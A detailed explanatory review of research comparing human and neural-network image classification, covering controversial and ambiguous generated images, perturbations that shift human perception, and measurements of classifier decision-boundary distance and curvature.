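For a tie between golden retriever and Labrador, B is 0.5 for each of these breeds and 0 for all others. An image with probabilities of 0.48 and 0.42 has a distance of 0.11, and one with 0.10 and 0.88 has a distance of 0.52. Almost all of the 0.11 comes from the 10% assigned to other breeds, since an exact tie at 0.45 each would still have a distance of 0.105. The measure therefore excludes images on which two classes tie but a third has a higher probability.

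## Images made to divide classifiers and people

Several research groups have recorded what people see in generated images. Images near a network's decision boundary are sometimes ambiguous to people too, but people often find them clear or meaningless. The result depends on which network guided the image generation and how natural the images look.

### Controversial stimuli

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, generated images that two models classify differently, each with high confidence. For models A and B and classes a and b, the search maximises

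c(x) = min{ p_A(a), 1 − p_A(b), p_B(b), 1 − p_B(a) }

p_A(a) is the probability, according to model A, that the image x contains class a. The researchers gave each class a separate output instead of using softmax, so a model can find several classes in an image or none. Suppose model A gives 0.95 for "3" and 0.10 for "7", while model B gives 0.90 for "7" and 0.20 for "3". The score is then the smallest of 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.80, which is 0.80. The researchers required at least 0.75. The search starts from noise and uses gradient ascent, so it is feature visualisation with two networks and opposing targets.

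An ordinary adversarial search relies on the assumption that the perturbation leaves the correct label unchanged. Controversial stimuli, which are images that two models classify differently, don't require this assumption because at least one of the models must be wrong. Comparing the models' labels with people's answers then shows which model was wrong, or whether both were.

Golan and colleagues compared nine models trained on MNIST and seven trained on CIFAR-10. Some were ordinary classifiers, which learn only to assign labels. Others were partly or wholly generative, meaning they also learn what the images look like. Participants rated how likely each class was to be present on a five-point scale from 0% to 100%, and the researchers correlated these ratings with each model's outputs.

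| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 30 | 60, in two groups |
| Images per participant | 720 controversial, 100 ordinary | 420 controversial, 60 ordinary |
| Best predictor of people's ratings | a generative model with one network per digit | a classifier also trained to model the distribution of images |
| Next best | a simple generative model that compares pixels | two adversarially trained classifiers |
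| Worst | ordinary classifiers and one adversarially trained classifier | the simple generative model |

No model predicted a participant's ratings as well as the average of the other participants did.

When two ordinary MNIST classifiers disagreed, the images mostly looked meaningless, even if one of the classifiers had also been trained on pictures that weren't digits. When an ordinary classifier disagreed with a generative model, people could almost always recognise the digit that the generative model predicted. Some controversial images were ambiguous to people, but the models usually disagreed for other reasons.

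The ranking also depends on the mixture of images. On ordinary MNIST digits alone, both generative models predicted people's ratings worse than the ordinary classifiers. On ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, the best predictor was a VGG-16 first trained on ImageNet. Controversial images outnumbered ordinary ones by about seven to one, so the overall ranking mostly reflects how the models handle unnatural images.

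In pilot runs for CIFAR-10, some participants gave zero to every class whenever an image looked unnatural. Golan and colleagues therefore told participants that every image contained hints of at least one class, and asked them to give at least 25% to any class the image reminded them of. This made the ratings more sensitive to faint resemblances. But participants who gave a class 25% might not have noticed the object without being told to look for it.

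### Guiding images towards a boundary

In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to make images that people would recognise as digits but disagree about. They used classifiers to guide a diffusion model, which kept the images close to real handwriting. Earlier methods without such a model often produced images that people couldn't recognise and labelled almost at random.

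They used two kinds of guidance. Uncertainty guidance uses one classifier and gives two digits, such as 3 and 7, equal target probabilities:

L = H(p, q), with q(3) = q(7) = 0.5

Controversial guidance uses two classifiers and gives them different targets:

L = H(p₁, q₁) + H(p₂, q₂), with q₁ concentrated on 3 and q₂ on 7

p is a classifier's predicted distribution over the ten digits, q is the target distribution, and H is the cross-entropy, −Σₖ q(k) ln p(k). The table shows both losses for two cases, with the uncertainty loss calculated for classifier 1.

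| Predictions | Uncertainty loss | Controversial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both classifiers give 50% to 3 and 50% to 7 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| Classifier 1 gives 95% to 3 and 5% to 7, classifier 2 the reverse | 1.52 | 0.10 |

A controversial image therefore lies between the two classifiers' boundaries, far enough from both that each classifier is confident. For example, if a 3 gradually turns into a 7, and classifier 1 changes its answer 60% of the way along and classifier 2 at 40%, the images in between are controversial. People who change their answer at 50% will find those images ambiguous, but people who change at 30% will see a 7 in all of them. Controversial guidance can produce images that are ambiguous to people if the human boundary lies between those of the two networks.

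After generating the images, Wei and colleagues filtered them. For uncertainty guidance, both digits had to have a probability above 40%, the same range Gomes and colleagues used. For controversial guidance, each classifier had to predict its intended digit with a probability above 90%.

A further filter removed images that didn't look like digits. In a preliminary experiment, people judged whether each of about 20,000 generated images was a digit. The researchers trained a small network to predict the share who said yes, and its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the actual shares. They kept only images with a predicted share above 50%, and also used the network to guide the generation.

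The researchers selected 20,000 images for the main experiment. Half came from uncertainty guidance with five classifiers, and half from controversial guidance with the ten possible pairs of these classifiers. The classifiers were a vision transformer, a small VGG, CORnet-Z (a network modelled on the visual cortex), a simple fully connected network and a logistic regression. Their accuracy on MNIST ranged from 92.7% for the logistic regression to 98.9% for CORnet-Z.

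### What people saw in the variMNIST images

Wei and colleagues recruited 400 people online and asked each to identify the digit in 500 images, with no time limit. They excluded 154 people who scored below 70% on ordinary digits mixed in with the other images. The remaining 246 gave 116,715 answers about 19,943 images, which make up the variMNIST data set.

The researchers sorted the images by the shares of people who chose the two target digits, p₁ and p₂.

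| Outcome | p₁ + p₂ | Smaller of p₁ and p₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Success | at least 80% | at least 10% |
| Bias | at least 80% | below 10% |
| Failure | below 80% | any value |

Success and bias images together made up close to 80% of the total, so the guidance usually produced one of the intended digits. But only the success images were ambiguous to people in the intended way. Nearly everyone saw the same digit in any given bias image.

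Wei and colleagues plot the overall success and bias rates separately but give a figure only for their sum. They also give success rates for some digit pairs. The highest were for 1 and 7, 1 and 2, and 4 and 9, each above 35%, and the lowest were for 1 and 8, 2 and 9, and 7 and 8, each below 3%. The average over all pairs must be lower than the rate for the best ones, so bias probably accounts for more than half of the 80% total.

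Individual images are also hard to classify, because each received only about six answers. One person out of six is 17%, so a split of five to one counts as a success. But if 10% of all people would see the second digit, all six would still agree 53% of the time, and the image would count as bias. Averages over thousands of images are more reliable than the label of any one image.

Under controversial guidance, people chose the digit intended for VGG or CORnet-Z nearly 60% of the time, compared with about 30% for the vision transformer and the fully connected network, and about 20% for the logistic regression. When a strong classifier disagreed with a weak one, people usually agreed with the strong one. Pairing VGG with CORnet-Z produced the most successes and the fewest biased images, as one would expect if people's decision boundary often lies between theirs.

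Controversial guidance had a higher success rate than uncertainty guidance, and their bias rates were similar. Images on one network's boundary were therefore ambiguous to people less often than images between two networks' boundaries.

People also took longer to respond to images they disagreed about. Response time had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the entropy of their answers, a measure of disagreement. This suggests that much of the disagreement came from real difficulty rather than carelessness.

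### Teaching networks which images people find ambiguous

Wei and colleagues then fine-tuned the five classifiers on people's answers, mixed with an equal number of ordinary MNIST digits. They held back 20% of the data for testing. On average, the fine-tuned networks predicted people's answers about 20 percentage points more accurately than the originals. Average accuracy on ordinary MNIST hardly changed, though the logistic regression became less accurate.

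The change was even larger for uncertainty. The rank correlation between the entropy of VGG's predictions and the entropy of people's answers rose from 0.08 before fine-tuning to 0.74 afterwards.

The starting figure is low partly because of how the researchers made the images. VGG guided about 6,000 of the 20,000, either alone or in a pair. The filters kept only images on which it was almost evenly divided or more than 90% certain, so for these images VGG's entropy mainly reflects the kind of guidance. Its uncertainty may track people's better on ordinary handwriting. Still, the rise to 0.74 shows that the images contain information about which digits people will disagree on, and that a small network can learn to use it. VGG had not learned to do this from ordinary training on single correct labels.

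The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of each network for each participant. This raised accuracy on that person's answers by about five more points, mostly on images with high entropy. With roughly 95 test answers per person, a gain of this size could be due to chance for any one participant, but accuracy improved for 241 of the 246.

Wei and colleagues also sorted participants into eight clusters according to how well one person's network predicted another's answers. The networks predicted answers better within a cluster than across clusters. This is weak evidence for distinct types of perceiver, because the clusters were based on the same predictions.

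A smaller experiment used generated pictures of nine groups of animals. Fine-tuning on everyone's answers raised accuracy by about four points, and fine-tuning on each person's answers added about two more. People were easier to divide over the animals than over the digits. The most successful pairs were bird and monkey, crab and insect, and frog and turtle.

### Images made for a particular pair of people

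Two people can disagree about an image even if they see it the same way. If both are undecided between a 3 and a 5 and choose at random, they will give different answers half the time. A stricter test is to predict which digit each person will choose.

For this test, Wei and colleagues brought 18 people into the laboratory in six groups of three, and formed every possible pair within each group. Each person first identified the digits in about 500 variMNIST images, and the researchers fine-tuned a network on that person's answers. For each pair, they then used controversial guidance to generate images, which aimed to make one person's network predict one digit and the other person's network predict a different digit. Each pair saw about 180 of these images.

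An image counted as a success if the two people chose different target digits. The targeted ratio is the share of successes in which each person chose the digit intended for them:

targeted ratio = intended splits / (intended splits + reversed splits)

If one person is meant to see a 4 and the other a 9, but the first answers 9 and the second answers 4, the result is a reversed split. Compared with the first-round images, the success rate rose by about 3 percentage points and the targeted ratio by about 12 points.

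The gain in the targeted ratio is the better evidence for lasting differences between people, because random answers should produce as many reversed splits as intended ones. Images that weren't made for a particular pair should have a ratio of about 50%, so the customised images probably reached a little over 60%. The method could predict the direction of a disagreement somewhat better than chance, but it barely increased the number of disagreements. Showing each image to the same person twice would help separate stable differences from momentary indecision.

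### Perturbations that change what people see

Wei and colleagues used a diffusion model to produce images that affect people. A robust network can do this without a generator because its gradients produce recognisable features. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used this property in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* to test how far a photograph must change before people see something else.

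The researchers perturbed photographs from nine animal classes using an ordinary ResNet-50 and three robust versions, which were trained against perturbations with an L2 size of up to 1, 3 or 10. The main experiments used perturbations with an L2 size of up to 30. Random changes within that limit don't affect people's judgements. Participants saw each image for 0.2 seconds and chose one of the nine classes.

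| Result at a size of 30 | Ordinary network | Robust network trained at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| People no longer choose the original class | rarely | about 90% |
| People choose a prescribed new class | no measurable effect | about 60% |

Random guessing would pick the prescribed class about 11% of the time. Mixing in part of a real photograph of the new class, with the same limit on the change, had no effect either. The direction of the perturbation therefore mattered much more than its size, for both people and networks.

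For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a change with an L2 size of 30 typically alters each value by about 20 brightness levels. That L2 size is ten times the one used to train the most effective robust network, but it is small compared with the distance between two ImageNet photographs, which is typically about 130. The changed image is therefore still much closer to its seed than to another photograph. However, people can see the change, and they also assign many of these images to the new class, which makes those images counterfactuals rather than adversarial examples.

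The robust network was still more sensitive than people. To disrupt people as much as a second network of the same type, a perturbation had to be about twice as large. Varying the display time from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds made little difference, so the effect doesn't depend on a very short glimpse.

The method also worked when the starting images were unlike the training photographs. At a size of 30, people chose the prescribed class 55% of the time for photographs from the internet and social media, and 70% for images of random noise. Some classes still looked unconvincing when the search started from noise.

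Gaziv and colleagues also aimed perturbations at two classes at once, such as frog and bird. Ideally, half of the answers would name each class. The results weren't perfect, but the pictures often combined recognisable features of both animals. An even split doesn't necessarily mean that people are unsure what they see, because everyone might notice both a frog and a bird but be allowed only one answer. Ratings like those Golan and colleagues collected would distinguish a picture of two things from a picture that could be either.

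### Effects too small to change the answer

Perturbations made using ordinary networks barely changed how people classified images, but they may still influence people more weakly. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested for this by showing people two altered versions of the same photograph and asking which looked more like a given class. Both versions clearly showed the original object, so people couldn't use it to choose between them.

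In one experiment, the researchers made two versions of a photograph, each perturbed towards a different class. They then asked people which version looked more like a particular class, such as which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat. They capped the change to each pixel value at between 2 and 16 brightness levels. About 390 people took part, and they could look for as long as they liked.

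People chose the version that the networks favoured slightly more often than chance. At two brightness levels they did so 52% of the time, while a network that had not helped to make the images did so 85.3% of the time. The log odds were 0.08 for people and 1.76 for the network, a more than twentyfold difference. Inattention may explain a little of the gap, because a participant who isn't looking will pick the favoured version half of the time.

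The effect was small, but it appeared for every tested class in three experiments with nearly 400 people each, and it grew with the size of the perturbation. In one experiment, the comparison image had the same perturbation flipped from left to right, which kept its overall statistics but removed its alignment with the photograph. In the omelette experiment, people's choices also changed with the class they were asked about, so they can't simply have picked the more distorted picture every time.

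The two studies' results are compatible because Gaziv and colleagues tested whether the class had changed, while Veerabadran and colleagues looked for a slight shift towards another class. In a separate test with single images, participants in the Veerabadran study made few mistakes even at 16 brightness levels. A shift this small won't change the answer for a clear photograph, but it might for one that already divides people. Neither study's main experiments began with ambiguous photographs.

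Veerabadran and colleagues also compared perturbations from a convolutional network with those from a network based on self-attention, the mechanism used in vision transformers. When people saw one of each, they more often chose the self-attention network's version as the better example of the target class. Its perturbations contained more edges, and people's preferences were weakly correlated with this difference, at 0.16. People tend to rely on shape. Both networks relied more on texture, but the self-attention network relied on shape somewhat more than the convolutional network did.

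The format of the question can make people and networks seem to agree. Someone who has to choose between a few labels may pick one by colour alone, without seeing the object. Zhou and Firestone (2019) found in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that people can often anticipate the labels networks give to adversarial images, including ones that look like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) disputed this in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* They found that agreement was weak and fell almost to chance when they controlled for which images and answer options participants saw.

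This objection matters less for the omelette experiment, where choices between the same two pictures depended on the question. But Wei and colleagues required an answer from 0 to 9, so some of the disagreement in variMNIST could come from people guessing about poor digits. Their filter for images that look like digits reduces this problem, but a "none of these" option would have measured it.

### Comparing boundaries along a graded series

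Most of these experiments show whether people and networks disagree about an image, but not how far apart their category boundaries are. Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026) measured this distance in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, using a series of pictures that changes gradually from a duck to a rabbit.

They generated the pictures with Stable Diffusion, which turns a text description into a list of numbers before drawing it. Mixing the numbers for "a duck" and "a rabbit" in different proportions gives intermediate pictures:

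e(α) = (1 − α) · e_duck + α · e_rabbit

They used five values of α from 0.3 to 0.7 and six guidance scales, which control how strongly the picture follows the description. They made ten pictures for each combination, 300 in total. Nineteen people saw each picture for half a second and chose "duck" or "rabbit". Another 20 people did the same for a series from elephant to rabbit.

The researchers fitted a curve to the answers:

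P(rabbit) = λ + (1 − 2λ) / (1 + exp(−β(α − α₀)))

α₀ is the boundary, where both answers are equally likely. β determines how sharply the answers change there, and λ allows for occasional mistakes far from the boundary. The researchers fitted the same curve to eight ImageNet classifiers, after converting each classifier's probabilities into simulated duck or rabbit answers. The table gives the boundaries for people and four of the classifiers at a guidance scale of 7.5.

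| | Duck–rabbit boundary | Elephant–rabbit boundary |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.480 | 0.501 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.419 | 0.490 |
| Vision transformer | 0.455 | 0.464 |
| AlexNet | 0.418 | 0.523 |
| CORnet-S | 0.399 | 0.487 |

In the duck–rabbit series, all eight classifiers switched to "rabbit" earlier than people did at every guidance scale. Although the difference looks small, the fitted curves imply that at α = 0.45, near the boundary, people would answer "rabbit" about a third of the time and ResNet-50 about 70% of the time. The elephant–rabbit boundaries were closer together, and AlexNet's was on the elephant side of the midpoint. CORnet-S, whose design is based on biological vision, was no closer to people than the other networks were.

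Hu and colleagues also report that the classifiers' answers generally changed more sharply than people's. This result is less certain because some of the reported slopes lie outside their confidence intervals. At a guidance scale of 7.5, for example, the slope for people is 6.37, but its confidence interval is 4.38 to 5.90.

The classifiers could tell ducks from rabbits when the pictures weren't mixed. Seven of them correctly classified all 120 pictures made from a description of only a duck or only a rabbit, and AlexNet made one mistake. A general failure to recognise generated animals therefore can't explain the shift.

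The choice of classes may be part of the explanation. ImageNet has no general class for ducks, so the researchers used "drake" and "red-breasted merganser" for ducks and three classes for rabbits and hares. A hybrid that vaguely resembles a duck may not resemble either of these two kinds. The calculation also ignores the other 995 classes. A classifier could give one of those classes the highest probability and still count as evenly divided between duck and rabbit, so some pictures at the fitted boundary may not lie on the classifier's actual decision boundary.

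## Measuring the decision boundary around test images

A series of pictures that gradually turns a duck into a rabbit crosses a network's decision boundary along a single line. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so it can change in 3,072 independent directions, and the boundary may be close in some and distant in others. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) measured the distance to the boundary in 50 directions around each of 100 test images. The distance grew slowly and smoothly with each added direction. Adversarial training moved the boundary away from the images and made it flatter.

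### DeepFool's repeated linear step

The historical baseline for such measurements is the *DeepFool* algorithm, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published in 2015. If the margin m were a linear function of the pixel values, with gradient g, a single step would reach the boundary by the shortest route:

δ = −(m(x) / ‖g‖₂²) · g

This step has length m/‖g‖₂, the distance in the earlier linear example. Real networks are not linear, so *DeepFool* recomputes the gradient and repeats the step until the label changes, much as Newton's method finds the zeros of a function.

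With more than two classes, *DeepFool* estimates the distance to the decision boundary with each other class and steps towards the nearest one, which may not be the boundary with the second-highest-scoring class. Suppose the logit for "dog" is 1 higher than for "cat" and 2 higher than for "horse", and the gradients of these two differences have lengths of 1 and 4. The estimated distances are then 1 for "cat" and 0.5 for "horse", so *DeepFool* moves the image towards "horse", although "cat" has the higher logit.

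On a CIFAR-10 network, the perturbations from *DeepFool* averaged 2.3% of the image's size, compared with 2.4% for the method of Szegedy and colleagues and 12% for a single gradient step. *DeepFool* took about a second per image, while the method of Szegedy and colleagues took more than 50 seconds.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm may not find the smallest perturbation. One reason is that it stops at the first change of label. Suppose the margin after moving a distance t is 3 − t − t². The margin starts at 3 and initially falls at a rate of 1, so the first step has length 3. The margin is then −9, so the algorithm stops without moving the image back towards the boundary, which is only 1.3 from the start.

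### Perturbations at right angles to one another

Paiton and colleagues wanted many short perturbations for each image, all in different directions. For each one, they solved this problem:

minimise 1/L(x + δ) + κ‖δ‖₂

subject to three conditions: a wrong class has the highest logit, every pixel value stays between 0 and 1, and δ is at right angles to all earlier perturbations of the same image.

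L is the network's loss for the correct class, so the first term falls as the network gives that class less probability. The second term penalises long perturbations, and a binary search sets its weight κ. Two perturbations are orthogonal (at right angles) if the products of their corresponding values add up to zero. The search for perturbations has no target class, so each one may lead to a different class.

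The first solution approximates the shortest route to the boundary, and each later one approximates the shortest route at right angles to all the earlier ones. Each search adds a constraint, so exact solutions could never get shorter, and the informative result is how quickly the routes get longer.

A perfectly flat boundary would allow only one such perturbation, because the first would point straight at the boundary and every direction at right angles to it would run parallel to the boundary. A linear classifier with ten classes has nine boundaries between the predicted class and the others, so exact searches would find at most nine perturbations, ignoring pixel limits. Paiton and colleagues found 50 for every CIFAR-10 image. Either the boundaries bend or the searches missed the exact minimum, in which case later perturbations could still point partly along the shortest route to the boundary.

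The search has to account for the limits on pixel values. Some earlier studies made orthogonal perturbations and then clipped the resulting pixel values to the permitted range, which changes the angles between the perturbations. For example, the perturbations (0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, −0.2) are at right angles. If the second pixel can only fall by 0.1, the second perturbation becomes (0.2, −0.1), and the angle shrinks to 72 degrees. Paiton and colleagues tested two earlier procedures on 100 MNIST images and found that no pair of perturbations was still exactly orthogonal after clipping.

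To find out what happens between the perturbations, they also drew 100 random directions from the space the perturbations span. They combined the perturbations using random weights from a normal distribution, so every direction in that space was equally likely, and then located the boundary along each direction by binary search.

Suppose two orthogonal perturbations both have a length of 1. The distance to the boundary halfway between them depends on its shape:

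| Shape of the boundary | Distance halfway between the perturbations |
|---|---|
| One flat boundary through both end points | 0.71 |
| An arc centred on the image | 1 |
| Two flat boundaries, each facing the image, that meet at a corner | 1.41 |
| Two narrow spikes pointing at the image | possibly much greater |

Paiton and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 with a WideResNet-70, a larger network of the same family. Each had an ordinary version and a robust version trained on perturbations of L2 size up to 0.5. The test images were ten from each CIFAR-10 class, and the networks classified all of them correctly.

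### How the distance grows

For the two ResNet-50s, Paiton and colleagues give the accuracy that remains when an attacker may use only the first perturbation, only the second, and so on up to the tenth. Dividing this remaining accuracy by the network's ordinary accuracy gives the percentage of images for which a perturbation reaches the boundary within a given distance.

| L2 distance | Ordinary network, first perturbation | Ordinary network, tenth | Robust network, first perturbation | Robust network, tenth |
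|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

An L2 distance of 0.25 corresponds to an average change of little more than one brightness level per pixel value. In the ordinary network, 89 of the 100 images have at least ten independent directions in which a change this small alters the prediction. In the robust network, only 12 images have any such direction.

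The distance grew less than proportionally with the number of directions, mostly over the first few. People could notice the changes from about the 20th perturbation for the robust network, but only beyond the 50th for the ordinary one.

The random directions gave similar results. Paiton and colleagues divided the longest boundary distance they found between the perturbations by the length of the longest perturbation. The boundary usually receded smoothly between the perturbations, but in a minority of cases it was much farther away. The ratios were consistently lower for the robust network. One hundred random directions seem to be enough for a stable average, because the averages varied by less than 1% when the researchers repeated the sampling ten times for one image.

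A more serious problem is that many of these directions leave the valid pixel range before they reach the boundary. Paiton and colleagues excluded these directions, which in some cases removed up to 60% of the directions for the ordinary network and 40% for the robust one. A long perturbation is more likely than a short one to push some pixel below black or above white. The boundary was therefore probably farther away in the excluded directions, and the reported averages make it look closer than it is.

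The problem was worse on MNIST, where most pixels are already close to black or white. In the space of the first six perturbations, about 90% of the boundary points for the ordinary network were outside the valid range. For more than 95% of the digits, the search found fewer than 30 perturbations. Paiton and colleagues describe the trends on MNIST as largely consistent with the others, and five training runs with different starting weights gave similar results. But the CIFAR-10 measurements are better evidence of how the boundary behaves in dozens of directions.

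Architecture made little difference. The ordinary ResNet-50 and WideResNet-70 had boundaries at nearly the same distances. Among the robust networks, the WideResNet's boundaries were farther away, as its higher accuracy under attack would suggest, but this difference was much smaller than the one between ordinary and robust training. Paiton and colleagues conclude that the training method matters more than the architecture or the accuracy on ordinary images. This conclusion is reasonable for these four networks, but the researchers trained each CIFAR-10 network only once, and both architectures are ResNets, so the result may not extend to others, such as vision transformers.

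### How the boundary curves

The boundary between the predicted class p and a rival r is the surface on which zₚ(x) − zᵣ(x) = 0. A smooth boundary looks flat close to any of its points, and its curvature measures how quickly it departs from that flat surface. A circle of radius R has a curvature of 1/R, and at a short distance t along a tangent from the point where it touches the circle, the gap between the two is about t²/(2R). With a radius of 10, the gap is about 0.05 at a distance of 1.

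A boundary can curve differently in each direction. For a direction v of length 1 that runs along the boundary, the size of the curvature is

|vᵀHv| / ‖g‖₂

g is the gradient of the margin, and H is the matrix of its second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes from place to place. Rescaling all the logits multiplies H and g by the same factor, so the curvature stays the same. The principal curvatures are the values in a particular set of orthogonal directions that includes the most and the least curved. A boundary among images with 3,072 values has 3,071 of them, and their average is the mean curvature. A positive value means that the boundary bends towards the image, as a sphere around it would, and a negative value means that it bends away.

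Many networks use units with an abrupt threshold, which divide the decision boundary into flat pieces with sharp edges and leave no curvature for H to measure. Paiton and colleagues therefore trained networks with smooth units. They measured curvature for 50 of the images, with ten perturbations each.

Every boundary point had both positive and negative principal curvatures. The boundary was more curved between an image and its adversarial example than between two test images. It was also more curved in the directions of adversarial perturbations than in random directions. In ordinary networks, the mean curvature near the images tended to be negative. Adversarial training flattened the boundary in both places, especially close to the images, but the difference was smaller in random directions. A smaller check on the WideResNet, with ten images and eight perturbations each, gave largely the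 same results.

Paiton and colleagues also argue that earlier formulas for curvature are wrong, and test them on spheres, where the right answer is known. This criticism is too harsh on the formula that Poole and colleagues published in 2016. On a sphere of radius 1 in five dimensions, every principal curvature is 1, and the Poole formula has an average error of 0.2. But the surface has only four principal curvatures, and the formula returns five values. If four are correct and the fifth is an extra zero, the average error is exactly 0.2. The same explanation fits all nine spheres in the test, and one extra zero among 3,072 values would hardly matter. Another formula, from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis, has much larger errors. In the version that Paiton and colleagues test, one step uses the gradient without dividing it by its length.

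### Which classes lie nearby

The 50 perturbations of an image can lead to up to nine wrong classes. Paiton and colleagues measured how evenly they were spread by their entropy:

H = −Σₖ qₖ ln qₖ

Here H is the entropy, and qₖ is the share of perturbations that lead to class k. The entropy is 0 if all perturbations lead to the same class and 2.20 if they are divided equally among nine classes.

| Original class | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, robust | WideResNet-70, ordinary | WideResNet-70, robust |
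|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 1.70 | 1.81 | 1.83 | 1.84 |
| Car | 1.01 | 1.26 | 1.47 | 1.44 |
| Bird | 1.72 | 1.59 | 1.69 | 1.63 |
| Cat | 1.56 | 1.97 | 1.53 | 1.41 |
| Deer | 1.41 | 1.98 | 1.55 | 1.80 |
| Dog | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.49 | 1.61 |
| Frog | 1.12 | 1.51 | 1.23 | 1.38 |
| Horse | 1.63 | 1.78 | 1.65 | 1.95 |
| Ship | 1.74 | 1.39 | 1.78 | 1.77 |
| Truck | 1.79 | 1.88 | 1.68 | 1.79 |

In the ResNet-50, adversarial training raised the entropy for eight of the ten classes. If the figures use natural logarithms, as the formula above does, the rise for cats from 1.56 to 1.97 is equivalent to going from about five equally common neighbours to seven. The fall for ships from 1.74 to 1.39 is equivalent to going from about six to four.

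The evidence from the WideResNet is weaker. Its entropy rose for only six classes, and for cats it fell from 1.53 to 1.41. Average entropy across all classes rose by 0.18 in the ResNet-50 and by 0.07 in the WideResNet. With only ten images per class, each class's figure is uncertain, and the large rise for cats may be specific to one network.

Paiton and colleagues interpret the more even spread as a sign that closeness between classes reflects similarity of meaning less in robust networks. This may seem surprising, because a robust network's perturbations look more meaningful to people. For example, the altered ships that the robust ResNet-50 classified as cars had acquired wheel-like shapes. One of these ships, changed by an L2 distance of 1.12, could pass for a car at first glance, but a horse changed by 1.20 was still clearly a horse.

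The two observations are compatible because one is about which classes lie nearby and the other is about how a picture looks as it is changed towards them. Changing a robust network's prediction usually requires adding features that people can see, even if the new class has little in common with the old one.

However, entropy doesn't measure how similar the classes are in meaning. It would be 0 whether every perturbation of a cat led to "dog" or every one led to "truck". A direct test would be to ask people how similar the classes are and check whether perturbations reach the more similar ones more often or at shorter distances. Without such a test, the loss of semantic order in robust networks is a plausible interpretation of a modest change in spread.

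### Isolated pockets or broad regions

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might be extremely improbable and yet lie close to almost every test image, as rational numbers lie close to every number. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, show that such a classifier is possible in principle. For example, a classifier that sorts every number correctly unless it is rational would almost never fail on a randomly drawn number, but there would be an error arbitrarily close to every number. They ask why training would produce such a strange rule and how the "pockets" of error would form.

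The measurements of Paiton and colleagues suggest that the errors near an image begin at a broad surface that lies close to the image in many directions, rather than in small, scattered pockets. The boundary usually stayed close in random directions between the perturbations, and its distance changed smoothly. If the errors were in scattered pockets, a search might still find many of them, but random directions between them would mostly pass through the gaps.

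This evidence is mainly about where a wrong region begins, not how far it extends. On MNIST, most of the adversarial examples were in a thin layer between the decision boundary and the limit of the valid pixel range. The comparison also excludes the directions that left this range, which could include some of the gaps between pockets.

Adversarial examples can still be improbable, as Szegedy and colleagues suggested, without being isolated. On average, a random perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image has only 50/3,072, or 1.6%, of its squared length in any given set of 50 orthogonal directions, which corresponds to about an eighth of its length. Random noise can therefore miss a broad region of errors that a directed search finds immediately.

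In *How Many Dimensions Are Required To Find an Adversarial Example*, Godfrey (2023) let attacks change an image only within a limited set of dimensions. The networks tested, including a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, remained vulnerable, but adversarial examples became harder to find as the set shrank. The same would happen with a linear margin. A random tenth of the directions contains about 32% of the gradient's length, so the perturbation would have to be about 3.2 times as long. The gradual increase in difficulty fits a broad boundary better than scattered pockets.

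### How much the distance depends on the search

Every distance found by searching for a perturbation is an upper bound on the image's true distance to the decision boundary. How far it exceeds the true distance depends on the algorithm, the time allowed and even the software.

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks in *AttackBench*. They allowed each implementation up to 2,000 forward and backward passes combined per image. Since the true distance from an image to the decision boundary is unknown, they used the shortest distance any implementation found for that image as the reference.

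To score an attack, they plotted the share of images that the network still classifies correctly as the permitted perturbation grows. A better attack makes this curve fall sooner. The score is the area above the attack's curve as a percentage of the area above the reference curve, both measured up to the point where the reference curve reaches zero. A score of 100 is a perfect match. For example, suppose four images are first misclassified at perturbations of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 in the reference, and at 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8 under the attack. The attack scores 50 because the area above its curve is half the reference area.

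The table compares two implementations of *DeepFool* with DDN, the best-scoring method for L2 distances on CIFAR-10. DDN controls the direction and length of a perturbation separately, and shortens it after each success.

| CIFAR-10 network | *DeepFool*, Foolbox library | *DeepFool*, ART library | DDN, Foolbox library |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.2 | 47.9 | 98.0 |
| Certified defence | 57.6 | 44.9 | 88.7 |
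| Adversarial training for unfamiliar attacks | 27.1 | 19.8 | 97.9 |
| Defence that obscures the gradient | 0.9 | 0.8 | 83.2 |
| Adversarial training with extra data | 50.0 | 48.1 | 96.6 |
| Average | 40.6 | 32.3 | 92.9 |

*DeepFool* needs much less computation than DDN. On the undefended network, the Foolbox version used about 160 passes per image, while DDN used its full 2,000. *DeepFool* is therefore still useful for a quick estimate, but its error varies so much between networks that comparing *DeepFool* distances could rank the networks wrongly.

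Software defaults also affect an attack's score. In the ImageNet tests with L2 distances, one implementation of the APGD attack scored 95.9, while the original code scored 36.2. Cinà and colleagues found that the two versions used different loss functions by default.

Combining several methods gives tighter bounds on the distance to the boundary, because the shortest distance found for each image can come from any of them. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) designed such combinations using 17 robust networks and tested them on 13 others. For L2 distances, allowing 12,000 passes instead of 4,000 raised the average score from 98.8 to 99.6. On one ImageNet network, the widely used AutoAttack suite left 20.3% of images correctly classified at an L2 perturbation size of 3. The combined search reduced this to 16.8% with 4,000 passes and 15.5% with 12,000.

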